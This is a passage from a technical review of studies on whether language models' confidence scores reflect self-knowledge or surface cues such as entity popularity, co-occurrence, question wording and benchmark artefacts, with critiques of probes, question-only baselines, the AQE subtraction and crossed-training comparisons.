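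In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to six older models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and GPT-3.5. They asked the models to name the directors of about 11,000 films, the performers of about 2,200 songs and the birthplaces of about 13,300 basketball players. They measured popularity as the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity, and co-occurrence as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both entities. They replaced every value with its rank so that a few extremely famous names couldn't dominate the results, and they controlled for two cues at a time. They left the Qwen2.5 models out of the basketball analysis because none got more than 8% of the birthplaces right.

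That leaves 15 combinations of model and dataset. Co-occurrence between the question's entity and the right answer was the strongest predictor of accuracy in 11 of them, including all six on songs, where its partial correlations ran from 0.21 to 0.39. On films, the film's popularity was nearly as strong a predictor and sometimes a stronger one, as with Qwen2.5-7B (0.315 against 0.285). The right director's popularity added nothing. Ni and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of co-occurrence, models did better when the answer accounted for a larger share of the entity's popularity. If two films co-occur equally often with their directors, the question is easier for the film with fewer other associations.

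On basketball, the popularity of the correct city was the best predictor for Llama 3 and Qwen2, at 0.26 and 0.32. Guessing probably explains this. A model that hasn't learned a player's birthplace can guess a big city and will sometimes be right, so its accuracy overstates how many big-city birthplaces it has learned. GPT-3.5's errors fit this explanation, because it repeated a small set of cities. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong answers on films.

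Partial correlation removes only what the control variable measures. Suppose popularity is linked to confidence only through co-occurrence, which has a correlation of 0.60 with popularity and 0.70 with confidence. Popularity and confidence then have a correlation of 0.42 (0.60 × 0.70), and their partial correlation is zero. If a noisy count of co-occurrence lowers the first two correlations by 30%, to 0.42 and 0.49, the partial correlation rises to 0.27. Many of the coefficients in *Popular but Wrong* are no larger than that, and Wikipedia articles are only a small and unusual part of these models' training data.

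### Popular wrong answers

Ni and colleagues report that when models are wrong, they tend to give famous or closely associated names. Their figures support this much better for basketball than for films or songs. A model naming directors at random would pick someone more famous than the right answer about half the time, or slightly more often because the questions it fails tend to have less famous answers. For the five open models, the wrong answer was the more popular one in 48–64% of errors on films, 44–60% on songs and 69–79% on basketball. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern on films, where the directors it wrongly named typically had articles in 5 languages and the right ones in 21.

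Wrong answers that co-occur with the question's entity more than the right answer does are even less common. They made up 5–10% of the open models' errors on films and 9–16% on songs, but 33–47% on basketball. The models thus seem to drift toward these answers mainly on basketball, a subject they know very little about, where they got at least 86% of questions wrong.

This does not show whether such answers also receive more confidence. The table gives each cue's partial correlation with confidence, as a range across models, for wrong answers only.

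| Dataset | Popularity of the question's entity | Popularity of the model's answer | Co-occurrence of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, six models | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Songs, six models | −0.01 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Basketball, three models | 0.16 to 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

On films and songs, models were more confident in wrong answers that often appear alongside the question's entity. Larger models showed the same tendency, and among the Qwen2.5 models, the correlation on films went from 0.20 at 7 billion parameters to 0.23 at 32 billion. The correlation vanished on basketball. The researchers attribute this to sparse data, since a player and a city typically appear together in only one to three articles, so co-occurrence varies little.

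For Llama 3 on films, confidence and co-occurrence correlate at 0.54 over all answers, but at only 0.26 among right answers and 0.27 among wrong ones. Much of the overall correlation arises because right answers have both high co-occurrence and high confidence.

Splitting answers into right and wrong doesn't hold knowledge fixed, because a model can know more about the subject in some wrong answers than in others. A model that names a film's producer when asked for its director has learned something about that film, and its higher confidence may reflect this partial knowledge. The fame of the film or song, which is the cue a reader could take from the question, is only very weakly related to confidence in wrong answers.

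### Famous distractors in multiple-choice questions

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, accuracy fell to 3% for the most popular choices while confidence barely changed. Most of that drop results from how the researchers built the questions.

GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 questions, and the researchers used them to build several four-option versions of the questions. They scaled popularity within each question so that the most popular option scores 1. In the harshest version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one, so any option that scores 1 is wrong.

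The study's lowest group contains choices scoring up to 0.3, and its highest contains those above 0.7. If a model chose at random between options scoring 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, where the last is correct, a graph of its results would show accuracy falling from 100% in the lowest group to zero in the highest while confidence stayed at 0.25, even though the model has no preference for famous names.

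The paper is inconsistent about which versions the figures cover, but an accuracy of 3% fits only the versions with famous distractors. In the reverse version, which makes the right answer the most popular option, every choice scoring 1 is correct. The paper's fuller breakdown gives accuracies of 0.46, 0.57 and 0.04 for the low, middle and high popularity groups. Accuracy therefore drops sharply in the high group, where the design puts the wrong answers, rather than declining steadily with popularity.

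Comparing versions of the same question avoids this problem. Averaged over 22 open models and four datasets, accuracy was 42.5% with random distractors, 43.8% with famous ones and 43.3% in the reverse version. On EntityQuestions, which supplies more than three quarters of the questions, the models averaged 51.0% with famous distractors and 44.6% in the reverse version. The paper suggests this is because a world-famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out. Where GPT-4o hadn't supplied enough obscure distractors, the reverse version used random ones, so the contrast is weaker than it should be.

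The paper also reports that 29% of the errors with famous distractors occur on questions that the same model answers correctly in the reverse version, and it concludes that lack of knowledge can't explain them. But on EntityQuestions, where 14.2% of answers were wrong with famous distractors and right in the reverse version, the two average accuracies imply that about 21% went the other way. Many of these switches may come from changing the options rather than from fame.

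Tests of larger commercial models give better evidence that models are drawn to famous names. On 874 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, replacing random distractors with famous ones lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. These drops don't depend on sorting answers by popularity. The study has no confidence scores for these models, so it doesn't show whether they were more confident in the famous wrong answers.

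In the open models, an option's popularity seems to add little to confidence. With random distractors, the rank correlation between a model's confidence and the popularity of its choice lay between −0.12 and 0.05 on EntityQuestions, and between −0.03 and 0.10 on MuSiQue. With famous distractors, the correlation was negative for nearly every model on EntityQuestions, reaching −0.39 for Qwen2.5-32B. That model tended to be less confident when it chose a more famous option, partly because the right answer was among the less famous ones.

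### Length and wording

The film and song results suggest that models are more confident in popular or well-connected answers, but the multiple-choice results suggest otherwise. The results may differ partly because the two studies measure confidence differently. The multiple-choice study uses the probability of a single letter, whereas Ni and colleagues average the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which makes their score sensitive to length.

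Suppose a model gives the first token of a four-token name a probability of 0.40 and each of the other three 0.99. Averaging the probabilities gives the name a score of 0.84, while a one-token answer with a probability of 0.40 scores 0.40. Multiplying them gives 0.39 for the name and 0.40 for the one-token answer. The model therefore assigns the two answers nearly the same probability, and the gap between their average scores comes from the averaging.

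Fame could have a similar effect. Once a model has written "Alfred" in answer to a question about a film director, "Hitchcock" is nearly certain, whereas an obscure director's surname is harder to predict. Famous wrong answers would then get a higher average simply because their names are easier to complete. *Popular but Wrong* controls for popularity and co-occurrence but not for the length or predictability of the name, so it can't rule this out.

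In the multiple-choice study, scoring the full text of each option instead of its letter lowered the accuracy of the four models tested by only 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points and left the pattern of errors almost unchanged. In *Beyond Questions*, models that listed more facts per entity did not have significantly higher or lower F1 scores. That result compares 20 models, so it does not show whether one model's longer answers are more accurate than its shorter ones.

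Wording can matter much more, even when every other cue stays the same. He and colleagues took relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage, and asked about each pair in both orders. OLMo 2 32B answered yes for 71% of true marriages when the question named a very frequently mentioned person first and a rarely mentioned one second, and for 45% when the order was reversed. When both people were famous, the order made no significant difference. The two questions about each pair have the same entities, topic, co-occurrence and length, so a score based only on those cues would give them the same confidence.

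Because every statement in the test was true, the result doesn't show whether the model knew the marriage in only one direction or generally tends to answer yes when a famous name comes first. Adding false marriages to the test would distinguish the two explanations.

Rewording a question as a true-or-false statement also shifted the results, in opposite directions for different models. For twinned towns where one was mentioned very often and the other rarely, OLMo 2 32B accepted 18% of the pairs as questions and 37% as statements, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted 89% as questions and 71% as statements. Telling models that popular options might be wrong also had mixed effects, raising Llama 3 8B's accuracy on famous distractors by 2.8 points and lowering Qwen2.5-7B's by 4.2. It is therefore risky to assume that wording has a fixed effect, and a score trained on one model's answers to questions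 may be badly off when the same facts are presented as statements.

### From token probabilities to trained scores

These popularity studies all measure confidence by token probability, and none of their models was trained specifically to predict whether its answers were correct. Confidence scores from models with that training could depend on popularity more or less than token probabilities do.

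*Popular but Wrong* reported that Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy was 44% on films, 19% on songs and 8% on basketball, while its average confidence, based on token probabilities, was 88%, 84% and 80%. From films to basketball, accuracy fell by 36 percentage points but confidence fell by only 8. A trained score that learned only to recognise the three kinds of question could remove nearly all of the average overconfidence.

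Popularity is another cue that a learned confidence score could exploit. For the same model, a film's popularity had a partial correlation of 0.32 with accuracy but only 0.10 with confidence. The two analyses use slightly different controls, but they suggest that the untrained model uses popularity less than a good forecaster would. Training on graded answers rewards closing that gap, so the trained score may depend more on popularity than token probability does.

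The role of co-occurrence is harder to predict. For questions about films, right answers typically appeared with the question's entity in 9 to 24 Wikipedia articles, depending on the model, while wrong answers appeared with it in 0 to 2. Frequent co-occurrence is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, and Ni and colleagues improved their confidence estimates by adding it. Because it is useful evidence, a trained score based on both the question and the answer would likely keep using it. P(IK) is computed without an answer, so it could use co-occurrence only if the model's activations already indicated a likely answer.

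An auditor with access to the model before and after confidence training can measure the change by computing the same partial correlations for both sets of confidence scores, on the same questions and answers. If confidence correlates more strongly with the popularity of the question's entity after training, with co-occurrence held fixed, the training has probably taught the model to use popularity or something correlated with it. Errors in the popularity counts matter less in this comparison than in a single correlation, because the same counts are used in both correlations.

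## Predicting correctness from the question alone

Partial correlation accounts only for the cues an auditor has measured, but a trained confidence score could combine dozens of cues, including some that nobody has listed. A question-only baseline needs no such list. The auditor grades the model's answers, then trains a separate predictor to guess those grades from the question alone, without access to the model's internals. A confidence score could match this predictor without any self-knowledge, so the auditor can attribute at most the score's improvement over the predictor to self-knowledge.

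This limit depends on the quality of the baseline. If the baseline misses a cue that affects the real score, the cue's effect will be mistaken for self-knowledge. The comparison can also understate self-knowledge. For example, a baseline that picks up on an entity's fame will match many of the real score's predictions that may have come from stored facts.

### Arithmetic, where the cues are known

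Lin and colleagues ran an early version of this test on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They trained it to state its confidence in about 10,000 answers to arithmetic problems such as addition, subtraction and rounding. The label for each answer was GPT-3's average accuracy on that sub-task, such as adding numbers of a certain length. They concede that these labels can be poor for single questions. For example, the answer to 10 × 10 would get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

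Their question-only baseline was a logistic regression trained on the same labels, with the number of digits, the operator and the number format (1000 or 1,000) as features. These features also define the sub-tasks, so they captured almost all the information in the labels for the training problems. The informative comparison is therefore on new kinds of problem. One test set, "multi-answer", has questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. The other, "multiply-divide", covers multiplication, division, remainders and percentages. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

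| Confidence score | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, confidence as one of five code words | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| GPT-3, confidence as a percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| GPT-3, trained on individual grades | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| GPT-3, untrained token probability | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe on GPT-3 embeddings | 0.312 | 0.140 |
| Regression on question features | 0.297 | 0.177 |
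| The same constant for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Lin and colleagues compare the regression with the code-word version of GPT-3. On multi-answer questions, GPT-3's error is only 0.007 lower, which is too little to support any conclusion. Averaging over the same model's most likely confidence words, instead of taking the top one, lowers its error by 0.030, about four times that gap. The percentage version has a much larger lead over the regression, at 0.077. But GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 21% in training and 65% on this test set, so a predictor can gain a lot here just by raising its confidence on every question.

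The lead of 0.050 on multiply-divide is less convincing than it looks because the regression does worse than a constant. The regression had been trained only on problems like addition and subtraction, so it had no basis for judging how division affects a question's difficulty. GPT-3 had been trained on enough text to associate division with difficulty, which is general knowledge about arithmetic rather than about itself. The percentage version doesn't beat the constant either.

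Lin and colleagues conclude that these simple features cannot fully explain GPT-3's performance. This is fair, but it leaves open whether GPT-3 used better features of the question or information about its own abilities. The untrained token probability has the lowest error on multiply-divide, which suggests that the model had useful information about those questions that training on group averages did not teach it to report. Lin and colleagues stopped training at about 2,700 examples, after which further training brought GPT-3's confidence closer to the averages but no closer to the individual grades.

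### Swapping the answers

The scores that Kapoor and colleagues trained took both the question and the model's answer as input. To measure how much the question contributed, they replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades. For instance, if a model had correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, the training example might show "Sydney" and still carry the grade "correct". The answers no longer helped predict the grades, so the scores could learn only which questions tend to go with which grades.

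The score trained on swapped answers worked surprisingly well, about as well as a probe on the model's frozen activations, but it was clearly worse than a score trained on the real answers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that learning which questions the model gets wrong explains only part of the original score's success.

The remainder need not be self-knowledge, because a score computed with the real answer can reflect whether that answer fits the question, which any outsider who knows the subject could also judge. Seo and colleagues restrict their tests to predictions made before the model answers, because judging a finished answer may be closer to reading comprehension than to self-awareness. The swap may also have lowered the score's performance, since it was trained only on wrong answers and then applied to real ones.

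In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's activations with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise what a text is about. They trained classifiers on embeddings from OpenAI and from sBERT, a small open encoder, and compared them with probes on LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They tested both on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, without the multiple-choice options. The classifiers trained on generic embeddings did about as well as the probes.

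Predictions from an encoder that has never had access to LLaMA-2 can therefore be as good as those from LLaMA-2's own activations. So a good probe score is not evidence of self-knowledge, at least on this benchmark. The activations may still contain information about what the model knows. The probes used only the last layer, and training LoRA adapters inside the model worked much better, although this training may also make the model better at checking answers.

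### Cues that benchmarks supply

A question-only predictor learns partly from how people build and grade question sets. Besides topic and question format, Seo and colleagues found many incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Most questions about people's fields of work have this problem, so a predictor can learn to predict that the model will be marked wrong on any of them.

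Unlike a question's topic and format, a bad answer key doesn't affect how often the model is right, only how often its answers are marked right. A confidence score that relies on the key's errors will become less accurate when someone corrects them. SimpleQuestions, another set of factual questions, has a more extreme example of a bad key, where one question asks for "a TV action show" and only one title is listed as correct.

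Dates can also be a cue. Models have trouble with questions whose answers change, such as Barack Obama's age, and they can't have learned about events after their training ended. ConfabQA, a 784-question benchmark from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), includes events from before and after that point by design. Nearly every question about a later event names a year, and simple text features could tell the later events from the earlier ones about 95% of the time. A probe could score well on a benchmark that mixed easy older questions with recent ones by detecting the year.

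Seo and colleagues make a related objection to SelfAware, a dataset meant to test whether models know their limits. It labels questions such as "What is a happy life?" as unanswerable for every model, regardless of what the model knows. Recognising these questions takes reading ability. Kapoor and colleagues found that their trained score gave these questions lower confidence than an untrained prompt did. This behaviour is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the score reflects stored facts.

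Researchers can remove such cues by hand only if someone has noticed and tagged them. When Seo and colleagues used different topics for the training and test questions, question-only prediction got worse but stayed above chance, so other cues remained.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues' Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) uses subtraction to turn the baseline into an estimate of self-awareness. They begin with a probe on a model's activations as it starts to answer. These activations mix question-side information, Q, with model-side information, M. The probe's accuracy, A(Q, M), is easy to measure. They want to isolate A(M), the part due to model-side information, but nobody knows how to remove the question-side information from the activations.

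The derivation first assumes that the two contributions add up:

A(Q, M) ≈ A(Q) + A(M), and therefore A(M) ≈ A(Q, M) − A(Q).

It then needs a value for A(Q), which can't come from the same activations. Seo and colleagues encode each question with sBERT, which has only 22.7 million parameters, and train a classifier on the embeddings to predict whether the larger model answers correctly. The classifier has the same design as the probe. They assume that sBERT captures broad features such as topic and format about as well as the larger model does. They also assume that it knows so few facts that the gaps in its knowledge are unrelated to the gaps in the larger model's. The classifier's AUROC is the AQE, and the final estimate is

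self-awareness ≈ A(probe) − AQE.

The subtraction gives these results on ParaRel, which has about 25,000 questions in 31 topics. AUROC is multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

| Model and test questions | Probe | Question only (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, topics seen in training | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, new topics | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, topics seen in training | 89.88 | 85.98 | 3.90 |
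| LLaMA-3-70B, new topics | 68.66 | 53.29 | 15.37 |

(The paper prints the third difference as 2.90, but its own figures give 3.90.)

The 8B model's probe scores 88.76 at predicting whether the model will answer correctly, but a tiny encoder that sees only the question scores 82.61. The probe's score alone is therefore not strong evidence that the model can recognize which questions it will answer correctly. Both predictors do worse on new topics, where the success rates they learned for the old topics no longer help, and the question-only predictor's score drops further. Seo and colleagues interpret the wider gap as a sign that the probe makes more use of model-side information when the shortcuts are gone.

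Their other results don't all follow this pattern. For the Explain dataset, they asked models for open-ended explanations of about 15,000 people, places, works and events. With topics held out, the 8B model's gap shrank from 15.28 points to 6.66. They conclude that probes generalise poorly when answers are long.

On ParaRel, holding out topics also meant testing on different questions. The score for the 8B model's token probabilities, which don't depend on learned topic rates, still fell from 71.03 to 59.51 on the held-out topics. When the model was limited to one-word answers, the score rose from 69.23 to 73.12. The two sets of questions therefore seem to differ in other ways, and the wider gap may not come entirely from removing the shortcut.

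### Problems with the subtraction

The assumption that the contributions add up fails in the earlier example of famous and obscure entities. The popularity score there had an AUROC of 0.80 and the knowledge score had 0.95, so subtraction attributes only 0.15 to self-awareness. But the knowledge score ignores popularity, and its whole advantage over chance, 0.45, comes from stored facts. Subtraction gives the wrong result because it attributes everything that fame and knowledge can both predict to the baseline.

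Seo and colleagues describe AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order of the contributors. In the example, knowledge raises the score by 0.15 when added after fame and by 0.45 when added first, so its Shapley value is 0.30. Fame raises the score by 0.30 when added first and by nothing when added second, so its value is 0.15. AQE uses only the order in which the question comes first. This suits a cautious audit of what the baseline can't explain, but it doesn't measure how much of the score comes from the model's knowledge.

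Differences in AUROC are also hard to compare with one another, because a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. To see how much this matters, suppose that the question-side and model-side signals are independent and normally distributed. Each AUROC then corresponds to a value z, the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it, and the squares of these values add:

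z²(both) = z²(question) + z²(model).

For the 8B model on familiar ParaRel topics, the probe's z is 1.21 and the question-only predictor's is 0.94. The model-side z is therefore √(1.47 − 0.88), or about 0.77, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78. On new topics the same calculation gives √(0.285 − 0.036), or about 0.50, and an AUROC of 0.69. The implied model-side information fell even though the AUROC gap between the two predictors doubled. It also falls on Explain, from 0.81 to 0.65, so the two datasets now show the same trend.

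Real signals are neither independent nor exactly normal, so these estimates are no better than the originals. But a reasonable change of scale reverses the ParaRel result, so it is risky to conclude that probes use more model-side information on new topics. It is equally risky to divide 6.15 points by 88.76 and say that 7% of the probe's performance is self-awareness. An AUROC of 50 is chance, and counting only the points above chance would give 16%.

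The third assumption, that a small encoder has no relevant knowledge, causes the opposite problem. An encoder that contains few facts will also contain little information about which entities are famous. The wording of "Where was Daniel Bernoulli born?" doesn't show whether Bernoulli is well known, and sBERT may not contain that information either. LLaMA's activations probably do, since language models can estimate popularity quite well. A probe could use fame even on new topics, and the subtraction would count the benefit as self-awareness.

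Popularity is the most important cue for factual questions, so an auditor should add page views and the other measured cues to the baseline instead of relying on an encoder to supply them. A larger encoder would be better at recognising famous names, but it would also store more of the answers, which is a problem for any predictor built on another language model.

### Results on models from 2026

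Recent studies have repeated the comparison with other encoders and hand-picked features. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT, a text encoder, to predict from the question whether Qwen 3.5 4B would answer correctly. On BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, ModernBERT had an AUROC of 0.74, and a probe on Qwen's activations before Qwen answered had 0.81. On MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, the AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.63.

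The BBH questions came from 16 different tasks, so a text classifier could predict correctness well by learning which tasks Qwen is bad at. The MedQA questions are much more alike, and their text barely predicts correctness. Alkiek and colleagues suggest that success on medical questions depends on whether the model knows the fact. That is plausible, but the probe scored only 0.63 before the model answered, so most of this knowledge, if it is there, was not readable at that point. A second probe scored 0.83 after the model had answered.

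Kazei compared the probe with a stronger baseline, the best of four question-only predictors trained for each test. One used the words of the question, another used numerical features, a third added the topic, and a fourth added the difficulty that the question's author expected. For ConfabQA, the expected difficulty came from sorting questions into well-known facts, obscure facts and events that happened after the model was trained, so it partly measures fame.

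Against this baseline, Qwen3-1.7B's activations added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on ConfabQA, which is within the noise. On the 153 obscure questions, where fame varies less, the probe was 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. The same activations were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, adding 7.4 points. Kazei points out that a refusal is the model's own upcoming action, whereas correctness depends on facts about the world, and a model need not represent whether its answer matches those facts.

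The results on PopQA varied greatly between models. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, activations added 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 5.8. Kazei's procedure slightly favours the probe, because it picks the best of the probe's layers but the best of only four baseline predictors. He estimates the effect at a couple of points.

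Kazei suspects that the difference comes from later training. Meta's developers taught Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Such training would reward a model for representing what it doesn't know. About 83% of Llama's margin remained after Kazei dropped refusals from the evaluation, so the probe wasn't merely detecting upcoming refusals. However, these model families differ in many ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by training the same model with and without this stage.

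Llama's result is the best evidence here that activations can contain much more information than the question's wording. Because PopQA's entities vary in fame, an auditor repeating the test should check that the baseline includes page views before attributing the whole margin to stored facts.

### Adding the score to the baseline

Adding the real score to the baseline and checking whether the combined predictor improves is a better test than subtracting two separate results. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) includes such a test, but for predicting whether models were sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions rather than whether their answers were right. Adding activations to the baseline raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. With only 135 groups of questions, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so the gain could have been chance. The study's recommended default is instead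 to compare the probe with a fitted baseline on the same questions. In that comparison, the probe beat a baseline fitted to entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by only 0.033, and that interval also included zero.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the baseline. It studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. In each logic puzzle, the model was given a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe used the activations over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning to predict whether its eventual answer would be right. Only attempts that had not stated an answer within those tokens were included.

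| Predictor, first set of puzzles | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Probe on activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

Kirin found that the probe scored 0.243 higher than token probabilities, 0.118 higher than the word-frequency classifier, and no higher than DeBERTa, a text encoder. Comparing the probe only with token probabilities would have made it look more impressive. An auditor also can't tell in advance which question-only model will be a strong baseline, since the fine-tuned Qwen model did worse than a classifier that only weighs words.

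DeBERTa's result is also fragile. Ouro sometimes keeps writing after it answers and then gives a different answer. When Kirin graded the first answer instead of the last, DeBERTa's score dropped to 0.523 and the probe's rose slightly to 0.777.

The three text readers saw the first 48 tokens of reasoning as well as the prompt, so they are not question-only baselines. Where they match the probe, the information could still be specific to the model, but a reader could find it in the model's output without access to the activations. The question-only baseline uses the lengths of the proof and the prompt, and it came fairly close to the probe's score on this set.

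Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and fixed most of the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, including the length of the proof and which option was correct. An outsider facing a new puzzle wouldn't know the correct option, but the activations contained that information, so the baseline needed it too. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, so the activations did add predictive information to the baseline.

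That gain of 0.053 has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 different splits of the data. The gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but the interval excluded zero for only 16 of the splits. The activations probably add a little information beyond the puzzle's features, but the evidence is inconclusive.

Earlier versions of this study combined the predictors incorrectly. Kirin had 24,576 activation values per answer and only a handful of surface features, and he compressed them all together before fitting the combined predictor. The surface features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined predictor was effectively the probe alone. Compressing the activations first and then adding the surface features solves this.

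Kirin also compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same puzzle, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. The probe gave the correct attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. But the word-frequency classifier reached 75%, so the signal was also present in the text. In most pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer sooner. Across all 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of the cases where that happened and in 52% of the others. It may mostly have been detecting that the model was answering early.

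These puzzles supply every fact the model needs, so the result concerns how its reasoning is going rather than what facts it has stored. The result also may not extend far beyond these puzzles. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe picked the correct attempt in 53% of pairs, which is within the margin of error of chance.

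## Comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's

A small text encoder is a weak baseline because it may not recognise which names are famous. A second language model of about the same ability does recognise them and can also identify hard topics, but it cannot access the first model's memory. If a confidence score draws on that memory, the first model should predict its own correctness better than the second model can.

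The test is fair only if both models learn from the same evidence. Suppose Alice and a friend who speaks the same languages both study the spreadsheet of Alice's past mistakes. Either can learn that she often makes mistakes in Portuguese, but only Alice can notice, as she starts a sentence, that she has forgotten the verb. If she still predicts her mistakes no better than her friend does, the spreadsheet is enough to explain her predictions.

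The equivalent for language models is crossed training. Researchers grade model A's answers and train both A and a second model, B, to predict those grades, then do the same with B's answers. A simpler test doesn't train either model on the other's grades. It checks whether each model is more confident on the questions it got right within the disagreement subset, the questions that only one of the two models answers correctly.

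### Two models with different training text

Kadavath and colleagues ran both tests in 2022 on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model's P(IK) on its own TriviaQA results. A alone answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and B alone answered 826.

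| Test questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right (650) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B is right (826) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) is higher on the questions it answered correctly, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would give higher scores to the same group of questions. Instead, each gives higher scores to a different group, so P(IK) must contain something specific to each model. The effect is small, and A's average P(IK) was below 0.5 even on the questions that only A got right.

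Because A and B learned from different grades, the model-specific part of each score could reflect the topics its own model does well on rather than self-knowledge.

Crossed training removes this explanation, because both models learn from the same grades. The table shows the AUROC for each combination.

| Model that makes the predictions | Predicting A's correctness | Predicting B's correctness |
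|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B is better than model A at predicting B, by 0.026, but A is no better than B at predicting A. Kadavath and colleagues call these results mixed but encouraging. They found similar results on the disagreement subset alone.

Both models may have a small advantage in predicting themselves, even though only B appears to. B also knew more of the answers and may be better at this kind of prediction in general, which would hide A's advantage. Suppose that using B instead of A as the predictor adds *d* to the AUROC whichever model is the target, and that predicting oneself adds *s*. B's lead over A is then *d* + *s* when B is the target and *d* − *s* when A is. The unrounded leads are 0.0257 and −0.0002, so *d* and *s* are both about 0.013. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, so an advantage of 0.013 could also be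 noise.

### Larger models, with and without the answer

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated the crossed training with two much larger open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models wrote free-form responses to MMLU questions, and a judge model graded them using the answer key. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 of its own graded responses and, separately, on the other model's.

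In the version where the predictor saw both the question and the response, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen is the stronger model, scoring 83.5% on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%, so it can spot more of Llama's mistakes. This kind of comparison therefore mostly measures which model is better at judging whether an answer is correct.

Xiao and colleagues therefore added an "answerless" condition. The predictor sees only the question and estimates whether the named model will answer it correctly, as with P(IK). With no response to mark, a stronger model loses much of its advantage, so any private signal a model has about its own stored knowledge should be easier to detect. The table shows the AUROC in both conditions.

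| Model that makes the predictions | Qwen's correctness, response shown | Llama's correctness, response shown | Qwen's correctness, answerless | Llama's correctness, answerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.875 | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. In the answerless condition, they emphasise accuracy. When predicting whether Qwen was correct, Qwen was right 83.1% of the time and Llama 82.8%. When predicting whether Llama was correct, Qwen was right 78.2% of the time and Llama 77.6%. These accuracies can't show whether models have such private information, because none of the four trained predictors beat one that always said "correct", which would score about 83.5% on Qwen and 78.3% on Llama.

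AUROC is more informative. In the answerless condition, Qwen's AUROC is 0.031 higher than Llama's when predicting Qwen and 0.006 higher when predicting Llama. The same calculation as before gives Qwen a general advantage of about 0.019 and each model an advantage of about 0.013 in predicting itself, which happens to match the 2022 result. The self-advantage is smaller for pairs of smaller models, at 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

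All of these estimates are positive, but differences of about 0.01 may be ordinary variation between training runs. The paper reports Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC for predicting itself as 0.719 in one table and 0.730 in another. The experiments are evidence against a large self-advantage, but they can't distinguish a small one from none.

Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and four of the models predicted at least two others better than they predicted themselves. One possible reason is that models tend to find their own answers more plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues noticed in 2022. This bias could hide private information in any test where a model judges its own finished answers.

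### Learning from many models' records

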